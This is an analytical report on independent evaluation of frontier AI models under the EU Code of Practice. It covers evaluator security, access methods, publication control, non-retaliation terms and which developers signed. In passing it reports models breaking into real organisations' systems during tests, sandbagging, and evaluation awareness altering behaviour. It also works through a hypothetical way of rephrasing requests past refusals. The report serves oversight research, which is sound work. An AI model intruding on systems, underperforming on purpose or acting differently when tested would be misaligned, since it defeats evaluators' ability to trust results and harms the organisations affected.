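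Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator's findings could also help attackers if they leaked, including fine-tuning data, methods of getting round safeguards and weaknesses in safety classifiers (separate models that filter prompts and answers). A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. An honest one that works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for sharing some information with evaluators but not with the public, namely that parts of it could help malicious actors and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

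Attackers may also target the evaluator. In August, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, a researcher without access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in an AI-written app silently switched off the login check. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its tests use a lot of computing power and because the model's developer had given it the credits free, with no spending limit.

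In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished data, including some from sensitive models. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it or had seen any non-public data, but it called both incidents near misses.

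Tests can also cause harm without an attacker. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems. Claude's prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, Claude broke in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not deliberately try to escape the test environment. Willison also quotes a news report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test conducted by the firm Irregular, which was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

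### The evaluators' reply

These incidents are a better reason to secure access carefully than to limit its depth. The key stolen in March gave access only to public models, because METR keeps credentials for sensitive models behind separate barriers. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications to a separate environment and added spending alerts where possible.

The Claude incidents came from a misconfigured network, and withholding logits would not have prevented them. A developer's own team could make the same mistake. A sensible condition would specify who isolates the test environment and require a check of that isolation before the first run.

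Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can contain the risks of giving evaluators access to fine-tuning and log-probabilities. They point to methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and logs of who opened which file. They also observe that AI companies already often undergo outside assessments that no law requires.

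The reply is convincing for access through a controlled interface, but weaker when one evaluator holds secrets from several companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence, so a serious breach could have harmed all four. Developers have good reason to expect stronger safeguards from such an evaluator than from a laboratory that tests one model for one risk.

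### Deep access without the weights

If the model's weights stay on the developer's systems during the test, the evaluator doesn't need a data centre that can withstand a €1 million attack. Apart from publishing the weights, every access method that Measure 3.5 allows after release can also work before it, and so can secure enclaves.

| Method | How it protects the weights | Cost to the evaluator |
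|---|---|---|
| Hardened interface | The evaluator sends requests, and the developer's servers return only permitted results | Limits on volume and on the types of test, and dependence on the developer's engineers |
| On-site work | The evaluator uses the developer's machines in its offices | Travel, staff time away from other projects, and private tests on someone else's computers |
| Developer-supplied hardware | The developer controls what the device can run and copy | Unfamiliar tools, delays in installing software, and possible monitoring |
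| Secure enclave | The model runs in a protected part of a chip that the evaluator can't read | Slow runs, difficult debugging, and more work to set up |

Anthropic uses on-site work for its embedded evaluation. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has given the six employees equipment and workspace. For on-site access after release, Measure 3.5 adds the words "including transport", which may mean that the developer should pay for travel. Appendix 3.5 omits these words, so an evaluator working before release should agree on travel costs in advance.

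A hardened interface usually burdens the evaluator less, but its limits can rule out some tests. Appendix 4.3 lists output rate limiting as one way to prevent the theft of weights. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte parameters and the developer limits the evaluator's connection to one gigabyte a day. A thief who hijacked the connection would need 1,000 days to copy the weights. An evaluator who reads only text would hardly notice the limit, since a gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens at four bytes each.

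Activations are much larger. If the model has 100 layers with 16,000 values each, stored in two bytes, every token produces

$$100 \times 16{,}000 \times 2 = 3.2 \text{ million bytes.}$$

The daily limit then covers about 310 tokens, less than a page of text. The developer can solve this by running the evaluator's probe on its own servers and returning a single score per token. At four bytes per score, the limit again covers 250 million tokens. However, the evaluator has to give the developer the probe, which reveals what the evaluator is looking for.

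A secure enclave could protect both sides because its chip can prove which software it is running. The developer would know that nobody can copy the weights, and the evaluator would know that the developer can't read the test questions. This would technically enforce the Code's rule against storing or analysing test data, rather than relying on a promise. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. Appendix 4.2 already commits signatories to using similar hardware to protect unreleased weights in use, "as appropriate", so some developers may have to build part of the infrastructure anyway.

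### When a condition becomes a barrier

The Code has no express test for an excessive condition. But its definition of "appropriate" as suitable and necessary, and its rule that signatories read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, suggest three questions:

- Does the condition protect against a threat that this evaluator's access creates?
- Would something less burdensome protect against it equally well?
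- Can the evaluator still do a sound test and report what it found?

The word "appropriate" applies to security protocols but doesn't appear in the clause on confidential information. A critic of a non-disclosure agreement would therefore have to rely mainly on the rule about purpose, which gives the developer more discretion.

A developer might accept only evaluators with a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor's assessment of an organisation's security controls. METR has a Type I report, which covers how the controls are designed at one point in time. Its other protections include hardware-based login, approved devices, a list of permitted applications, background checks on new staff and security audits at least once a year. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August funding update.

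If preparing for the audit and paying the auditor cost €40,000 (an invented figure), that would be less than 0.1 per cent of METR's new funding but more than a quarter of a €150,000 university grant. The certificate may still be a reasonable demand for an evaluator that stores architecture details from several companies. For three academics who test one model through the developer's own interface, a locked-down laptop from the developer would probably protect the model at least as well, so the certificate would be suitable but not necessary. The certificate also does not guarantee security, since METR already had its audit report when the attacker stole the API key in March.

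An unnecessary demand for certificates wouldn't become appropriate just because all the leading companies made it. A developer could argue that such general use makes certificates "best practice" under the Code, but the Code's glossary treats best practice as one way of doing what is suitable and necessary.

**Control over publication.** For METR's Frontier Risk Report, the four companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. This term would pass the test because it keeps trade secrets and dangerous details private and still lets METR publish its own conclusions.

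OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol went further. The best defence of such a term is that a conclusion can itself reveal a secret. For example, an attacker who reads that "the model can evade this screening program" learns which program to try. In most such cases, though, the evaluator could leave out the sensitive detail, such as the program's name, and keep the finding, so a right to block the whole conclusion is broader than necessary. It also fits badly with Measure 7.4, which is written on the assumption that evaluators control the publication of their findings.

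A better term would let the developer remove details and let the evaluator state publicly whether it agrees with the removals. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 is a precedent. METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons.

Keeping information from the AI Office is much harder to justify. Article 78 of the AI Act already protects the confidential information that signatories send it, so a clause that stops an evaluator from speaking to the Office adds little protection for trade secrets and makes supervision harder. However, Measure 7.4 only requires a signatory to include evaluators' reports as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a developer could write the confidentiality agreement itself and then cite it as a reason to leave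 a report out. That excuse should carry little weight, because the developer could also waive the agreement.

Another drawback of confidentiality is that it limits what evaluators can say in public. Under METR's policy, staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Outside official communication, they should also avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer is anywhere near a given capability. METR set this rule itself, and it is a sensible precaution. But as confidentiality agreements multiply, fewer of the people who know most about frontier models can speak freely about them.

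A developer that requires €10 million of insurance against leaks would have trouble calling an otherwise qualified evaluator unqualified for lacking it. Insurance would pay the developer after a leak, but it wouldn't get the weights back or make a dangerous finding secret again. It reduces systemic risk only indirectly, if the insurer insists on better security, and the developer can ask for that itself. A developer may still want compensation for commercial losses, and the Code doesn't forbid it to negotiate for that.

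A developer could argue that the three qualifications in Appendix 3.5 are a minimum and that it may add others. The wording permits this, since the appendix lists what qualification "requires" without calling the list complete. But each added requirement leaves fewer eligible evaluators. If a developer creates a shortage this way and then relies on the exemption for a failed search, a reading based on the Code's purpose should count against it.

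Because signatories must keep track of their key decisions, the AI Office can ask why a developer set a condition and which evaluators it turned away as a result. It could also publish a scale that ties security demands to the access an evaluator receives. The European Commission's summary of the proposed scoring system doesn't mention security. METR's categories would be a starting point. They separate access to public models from access to private models or hidden chain-of-thought, and put secrets about architecture and training in the strictest class. With such a scale, a small evaluation group could see in advance what security it needs for the test it wants to run.

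## What access and protection do evaluators get after release?

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Code commits the developer to give outside evaluators free access and not to punish them for their tests or publications. Both promises help the developer monitor whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update.

### What evaluators can use

According to Samwald and colleagues, "an adequate number" of evaluators get access to the most capable version of the model on the market, with its chain-of-thought "if available", and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, with any chain-of-thought it has.

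Which version of a model counts as "most capable" depends on the risk being evaluated. A developer that sells a general model and a variant fine-tuned for computer security may have to give the security variant to evaluators of cyberattack risk and the general model to evaluators of manipulation risk. Evaluators can also test the version with the fewest safeguards even if the developer doesn't sell it.

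The words "if available" are ambiguous but probably mean "if the model produces a chain-of-thought". A developer that hides the chain-of-thought from customers could argue that it isn't available, but that reading would give evaluators nothing beyond what customers already see. The interpretation matters for tests of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. The Future of Life Institute cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", and argues that nobody could have detected sandbagging without access to the model's reasoning.

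The developer can choose the means of access "as appropriate", from an API to publishing the weights. Publishing the weights doesn't always make access free in practice. For example, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters fills a terabyte of memory, and few university groups own hardware that can run it. A developer that publishes only the ordinary version must still give evaluators access to the helpful-only version, if it has one.

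### How evaluators get in

Evaluators have to apply to the developer, which must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications" and makes the selection itself. The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures may differ for each of the three items. For example, a developer could let 40 university groups use the released version, show ten of them the hidden chain-of-thought, and let three use the helpful-only version at the developer's offices. Stricter limits on helpful-only access make sense because a leak would do more damage. But even the smallest group must be adequate, and the measure applies to each systemic risk, so three biology teams with helpful-only access wouldn't cover cyberattacks.

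The Code sets no deadline for a decision, having dropped the second draft's target of access within 30 days. A developer also doesn't have to give reasons for a rejection or offer an appeal, and published criteria are of limited use to a rejected applicant who can't find out which one they failed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that connections to a company's staff seemed to help researchers get into access programmes, and that applicants without them sometimes never got a reply. This evidence comes from informal discussions among colleagues, so it may not be representative.

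### What the developer may do with the results

After release, a developer no longer needs permission to access, store and analyse evaluators' results, as long as it does so only to assess and reduce systemic risk from the model. It still needs permission to train its models on the inputs or outputs.

| Use of the evaluators' data | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the logs to fix a safeguard | With permission | Allowed |
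| Training the model to refuse the test prompts | With permission | With permission |
| Improving the product in ways unrelated to systemic risk | With permission | Not allowed |

The looser rule probably exists because customers, including malicious ones, can already exploit a flaw in a released model, so fixing it quickly matters more. But it also lets the developer watch a test and block only the prompts it sees.

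The Code doesn't make clear whether a developer may train a filter on an evaluator's test prompts. Its glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and a small classifier that filters prompts isn't one. A developer could therefore argue that it may train the classifier on those prompts without permission. That might reduce risk, but the prompts would no longer be a valid test of the filter. Evaluators should settle this in their access terms.

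### The promise not to retaliate

Subject to five conditions, the developer promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings.

| Condition for the evaluator | Example of a breach | Example of acceptable conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't intentionally disrupt the model's availability | Flooding the service with requests | The same test with express permission |
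| Doesn't intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in violation of EU law | Collecting other customers' chats | Finding a chat by accident, keeping it private and deleting it as soon as the law allows |
| Doesn't intentionally use access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security | Planning a real attack with a helpful-only version | Measuring in a controlled test whether the model could help with one |
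| Doesn't use findings to threaten anyone | Demanding money for silence | Announcing a publication date under an agreed policy |
| Follows the developer's public disclosure procedure | Publishing early without consent | Publishing after the waiting period |

The first three conditions depend on intent, so an honest accident doesn't cost the evaluator its protection.

The disclosure procedure must specify that the developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code doesn't cap the longer delay or specify who decides whether it is necessary. The 30-business-day limit appears only in the measure on monitoring after release, so it doesn't clearly apply to findings from pre-release tests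 such as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Code doesn't define retaliation. Presumably a lawsuit is legal retaliation, and suspending an account or revoking an API key is technical retaliation. Automatic suspensions are harder to classify. If a misuse filter suspends an evaluator's account because of the evaluator's test prompts, the testing caused the suspension, but nobody meant to punish the evaluator. Developers can avoid this problem by exempting evaluators' accounts from automatic enforcement.

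A developer can also respond to criticism commercially, by not inviting the evaluator to test its next model. The words "legal or technical" probably don't cover this, and an evaluator would have trouble proving why it wasn't invited.

### A worked example: a way past a safeguard

Suppose a university group has access to a released model and its helpful-only version. It finds that a certain way of rephrasing requests often gets past the model's refusals. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the released model answers 5 per cent of the questions correctly with plain prompts and 60 per cent with rephrased ones, while the helpful-only version answers 70 per cent. (These figures are invented.) The method therefore recovers

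$$\frac{60 - 5}{70 - 5} \approx 85 \text{ per cent}$$

of the performance that the safeguards had suppressed. Without the helpful-only version, the group couldn't tell how close 60 per cent is to the model's full ability.

The group reports the finding to the developer on Monday 11 January 2027. If there are no public holidays, the 30 business days end on Monday 22 February. Meanwhile, the developer may study the logs and strengthen its safeguards, but it needs the group's permission to train the model on the prompts. It must also check whether its justification for accepting the risk still holds. If the finding materially undermines that justification, the developer must update its Model Report.

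On 22 February the developer has no fix and asks for two more months. It has a reasonable case under the exception, because a working method could help attackers. The group could offer to publish the failure rate and the general type of weakness without the prompts. If this shorter version would hardly help attackers, delaying it is hardly "exceptionally necessary". If the weakness is so simple that any description reveals the method, the developer has a better argument, though it should still propose an end date.

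If the group had published on 25 January without the developer's consent, it would have broken the fifth condition and lost its protection. That alone wouldn't make the publication illegal. The developer would still need a legal basis for any claim against the group, such as its terms of use or the access agreement.

The method might also work on other companies' models, but the promise binds only the developer that made it, so the group would take a risk by trying the method elsewhere. It also may not know whom to warn. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said at a workshop in October 2024 that it isn't clear whom to tell when a flaw in a model's API also affects the companies that build on it. Measure 3.5 requires a disclosure procedure only between the evaluator and the developer.

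### What the measure leaves out

Evaluators have no claim to access if a company uses a model only internally, because the monitoring duty begins when a model goes on the market. They can receive an internal version only if it is a version of a released model with fewer safeguards. Under its framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of some internal deployments, where a model might circumvent oversight, but the framework doesn't mention outside access to them.

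The duty to give evaluators access ends when the developer retires the model, which makes it difficult for a second team to repeat an earlier test. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers often need continued access to a fixed version, but the Code doesn't require developers to provide this even while the model is on sale. A developer also doesn't have to give access for a particular risk if it considers the model similarly safe or safer on that risk.

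It is less clear whether the promise not to retaliate covers researchers who apply and are rejected, or who never apply. The glossary's definition of "independent external" doesn't mention selection, so the promise could cover any independent researcher. But the promise refers to "the independent external evaluators" and "their access", which suggests the people the developer admitted. This narrower reading is more natural. The Code's rule on interpreting measures by their purpose gives the wider reading some support, but not enough for a cautious researcher to rely on.

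Researchers without this protection can easily resemble attackers, because someone testing for misuse may send the same prompts as someone attempting it. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, or almost 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The report doesn't show how many belonged to researchers.

### Comparison with the safe harbour researchers wanted

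In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for independent evaluation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, under which companies would not sue good-faith researchers, and a technical one, under which companies would not suspend those researchers' accounts. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

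HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, has since written a similar promise for companies to adopt, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its launch on 20 January. A company that adopts the statement exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of use and promises not to sue, even if the researcher bypasses technical protections.

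| | Measure 3.5 | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Probably only selected evaluators | Good-faith researchers who follow the rules | Good-faith researchers testing an adopting company's systems |
| Account suspension | Covered as technical retaliation | Covered, with appeals and reinstatement | No separate promise |
| Conflicting terms of use | No express waiver | Waived for the research | Waived for the research |
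| Lawsuit by someone else | No promise | The company makes the researcher's good faith known | The same, on request |
| Wait before publication | Normally up to 30 business days | Usually 90 days | Not specified |

Evaluators selected under the Code get better terms on some points. They can publish sooner, and they get access to the chain-of-thought and the helpful-only version, which neither of the other texts guarantees. The five conditions are also fairly concrete, whereas in 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

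The Code and the proposal by Longpre and colleagues differ mainly in who gets protection. Longpre and colleagues argue that a legal safe harbour wouldn't shield attackers, because researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards. Judging conduct afterwards works less well for account suspensions, since a company must decide whether to block a suspicious user before it knows the user's intent. They suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers and take responsibility for misuse under their API keys. The Code also relies on vetting but leaves it to the developer being tested, which can still favour friendly researchers.

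### Terms of use in 2026

Developers' ordinary terms still restrict much of this research. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement prohibits customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Mistral's commercial terms prohibit security and penetration testing without its authorisation, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents.

The section of Anthropic's usage policy on attacking computer systems has an exception for security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, or within an authorised disclosure programme. Because the exception applies only to that section, it doesn't by itself permit attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. Terms vary a good deal between companies. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI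 as of November 2025 and identified particular complications for security researchers.

These terms don't necessarily violate the Code, because a developer can prohibit safeguard testing for customers in general and still allow it for selected evaluators. But an evaluator who accepts the standard terms has agreed not to do this testing, so the access agreement should expressly override those terms. Researchers without such an agreement still depend on the company's tolerance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks for researchers who probe models.

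### Has any signatory published its criteria?

Web searches up to early December 2026 that named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral found no selection criteria under Measure 3.5 and no programme opened to implement it. The searches didn't name Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. Criteria may exist on a page the searches missed, but criteria this hard to find would be of little use to applicants.

The closest match is the Researcher Access Program of OpenAI, which reopened on 3 February 2025, five months before the Code appeared. It accepts research on misuse and robustness, but it differs from Measure 3.5 in several ways:

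- It covers only publicly available models, so it offers no helpful-only version.
- Participants remain bound by OpenAI's usage policies. If OpenAI suspends their account, they can appeal through its help centre.
- Grants are capped at $1,000 in credits. If one run of a complex test costs $10 (an invented price), that pays for 100 runs. Even if the model fails all of them, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about 3 per cent.
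- OpenAI reviews applications every three months and may take another four weeks to issue the credits. An unlucky applicant could wait almost four months, by which time OpenAI may have released a newer model.

OpenAI's other offers to outsiders don't fill the gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows receive API credits but no access to internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a programme aimed at mathematics and science rather than the study of AI itself.

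According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators. Embedded evaluators could count towards the "adequate number" if they are independent and have access to the released models. The companies would still have to publish criteria under which other evaluators can apply.

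## Which developers signed, and which refused?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest public models, have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the commitments on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign any of it, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories.

### The list

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page listed 21 companies as signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The page doesn't show which of them make models with systemic risk, so the division below is an estimate.

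| Models with systemic risk? | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Yes, or probably | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI (one chapter) |
| Probably not | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |

Mistral is one of the less certain cases. Its Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. A rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the model crossed the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations if Mistral trained it on more than about 14 trillion tokens. That would not have been unusual, since Meta trained a model released the same month on 15.6 trillion.

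The evaluator commitments matter for the seven companies in the first row. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company may sign the Safety and Security chapter even if it neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk, but the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a small company on the list has a model to test.

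The list has changed, but only among the smaller companies. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the first version, from 1 August 2025, had about 26 companies. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28, again listing xAI separately, so at least two companies had signed late. By 1 August 2026 the Commission had dropped eight of them (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing) and added AI Studio Delta. It gave no reasons. Some companies may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or the Commission may have removed companies that don't develop general-purpose models. All seven companies in the first row were on the list before and after the change.

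### Why companies signed

A week after publishing the Code, the Commission asked companies to sign before their duties under the Act began. *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) promised that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they followed the Code, which would make supervision more predictable. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

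Mistral was the first leading developer to agree to the Code, and OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, the day after publication, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the Code, which the Board later did. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is mostly about data centres, education and start-ups, but it mentions the company's Red Teaming Network, a group of external experts who try to make its models misbehave, among its existing safety practices. OpenAI therefore already used outside testers, although experts whom a developer recruits for its own network don't automatically meet the Code's definition of independence.

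Anthropic announced on 21 July that it would sign the Code, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic said that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that the Frameworks it requires would build on the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. It also wanted the rules to stay flexible, because the industry was still working out how to assess systemic risks. The only third-party organisation it named was the Frontier Model Forum, which it credited with establishing common evaluation standards. The Forum is an industry body, so its work is no substitute for the independent evaluators in Appendix 3.5.

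Google was more reluctant. It agreed to sign on 30 July, two days before the Commission published the list of signatories. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. The last two concerns could easily apply to outside evaluation, which takes weeks and can involve confidential details of a model, but Google did not mention outside evaluation.

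Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on 18 July that the company would probably sign once it had read the documents, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with companies. Microsoft was on the first list of signatories two weeks later, although it had objected in April that the Act doesn't allow a code to make external testing compulsory.

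How voluntary the signatures were is disputed. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The prospect of smaller fines puts some pressure on companies to sign, but "forcing" is too strong, because Meta refused and continued to do business in Europe.

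### xAI's partial signature

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter. According to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an overreach.

For outside evaluators, xAI is in the same position as a full signatory because it has accepted both Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5. It loses the Code's benefits only for transparency and copyright, where it must show compliance by other means. xAI's choice of chapter is slightly surprising because it is by far the longest. The company objected strongly to the copyright rules but still committed to outside evaluation.

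### Meta's refusal

Meta could have done the same, but on 18 July 2025 it rejected the whole Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), he objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the Act.

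Kaplan did not specify the measures in these quotations, so it is unclear whether they included outside evaluation. His second reason closely resembles Microsoft's legal argument from April. The two companies made opposite decisions despite their similar complaints, which suggests that neither decided on the legal point alone.

Meta does not oppose all voluntary commitments on AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed and drafted an accord for the Trump administration. Microsoft and Amazon, both signatories of the Code, attended the event but did not sign the accord.

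The Act's duties on systemic risk apply to Meta regardless. Its Llama 3.1, the July 2024 model with 15.6 trillion training tokens, has 405 billion parameters, which gives

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations,}$$

almost four times the threshold. Meta's newer models belong to the Muse family. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), dated 7 December, announced that the company's Muse personal agent was available in the EU. Under the Act's preamble, a developer that builds its own model into a product and sells or offers that product in the EU has placed the model on the market too.

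Publishing the weights would not remove these duties under Article 55. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but this exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. That decision affects how outside researchers can evaluate the model after release.

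### The Chinese developers

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, were absent from the list of signatories in April, August and September 2026. Their reasons are not clear. Being based outside Europe doesn't exempt them, because the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

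But some of their models may fall below the threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The rule of thumb counts only the parameters in use, which gives an estimate of about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for training, a third of the threshold. The Act does not presume that a model like this poses systemic risk, and its developer has no duties under Article 55 unless the Commission classifies it as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities.

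Newer Chinese models may well have crossed the threshold, as developers train larger models for longer. If so, their developers are in the same legal position as Meta. A fixed compute threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because an efficiently trained model can be dangerous with a third of the compute.

### What a non-signatory must do instead

A company that has not signed the Code must show by "other adequate means" that it complies with the Act. The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they fulfil its duties, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models throughout each model's life, because the AI Office knows less about what the company does. The Office will typically want details of later modifications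 too.

Non-signatories are expected to receive more requests for information, but no rule requires this. Signing also doesn't exempt a company from questions about safety incidents. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about such incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A gap analysis would make outside evaluation hard for a non-signatory to ignore. Suppose a company that didn't sign has tested its model for biological risk using only its own staff. When it compares its measures with Appendix 3.5, it finds a gap and must explain why its evaluation is adequate anyway. It could point to a second internal team that repeated the tests, or to a detailed report that lets other scientists check the method. These measures could catch many mistakes, but both teams would still work for the company that wants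 to release the model. The company could also close the gap by hiring outside evaluators on its own terms.

A non-signatory's terms for external evaluators could be much looser than the Code's. The company has made no promise about allowing 20 business days for evaluations, providing helpful-only model versions or avoiding retaliation, and it could hire a firm that doesn't meet the Code's definition of independence. The AI Office would have to judge whether the resulting evaluation satisfied Article 55(1).

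### Outside evaluation at Meta

Meta has used outside evaluators without signing the Code. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed. Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. It makes good test results less reassuring, because the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

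Meta then investigated and found evidence that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. Most were external evaluations with publicly available materials, which Meta thought might have contributed. With only 20 evaluations, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent, assuming they were a random sample of similar ones. Still, an outside team raised a problem that weakens Meta's own evidence, and Meta investigated it and published the answer, which is much how outside evaluation was meant to work under the Code.

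Apollo's test would address only some of the risks if Meta used it as an alternative means of compliance. Evaluation awareness matters most for the risk of losing control of a model. Testing for it would give the AI Office little information about whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, so Meta would need other evidence for that.

Meta's framework partly fills the remaining gap. In it, Meta promises Safety & Preparedness Reports that cover its risk assessments, test results, reasons for release and known limitations. Their content resembles that of the Code's Model Report, except that Meta makes it public. However, Meta wrote the framework itself and can change it.

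Outsiders have less access after release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that the company offers the model to outside developers through an API. Researchers can therefore test it as customers, but Meta has not committed to the free and deeper access in Measure 3.5.

### How much of the frontier the Code covers

At the end of 2026, the Code covers most of the strongest models, with Meta's the main exception. In October, Meta said that its Muse Wonder matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If Meta is right, one of the four American developers at the frontier has made no commitment on outside evaluators. Even if Muse Wonder is somewhat weaker than Meta claims, it is probably capable enough for the Code's four specified risks to be relevant.

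| Developer | Outside evaluation before release | Access for evaluators after release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Committed, subject to exemptions | Committed, subject to exemptions |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | The same, for any model with systemic risk | The same |
| Meta | Voluntary | Ordinary customer access to Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No commitment under the Code | Anyone can test a model whose weights are public |

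The gap has different effects for open and closed models. Anyone with enough hardware can examine and retrain an open model, so evaluators may learn more about a DeepSeek model after release than they could about a closed model from a signatory. But testing before release matters more for open models because a developer can't withdraw published weights. The Chinese developers have not committed to such testing. Evaluators have no assured access to a closed Meta model before or after release, although Meta could withdraw the model if evaluators found a serious problem.

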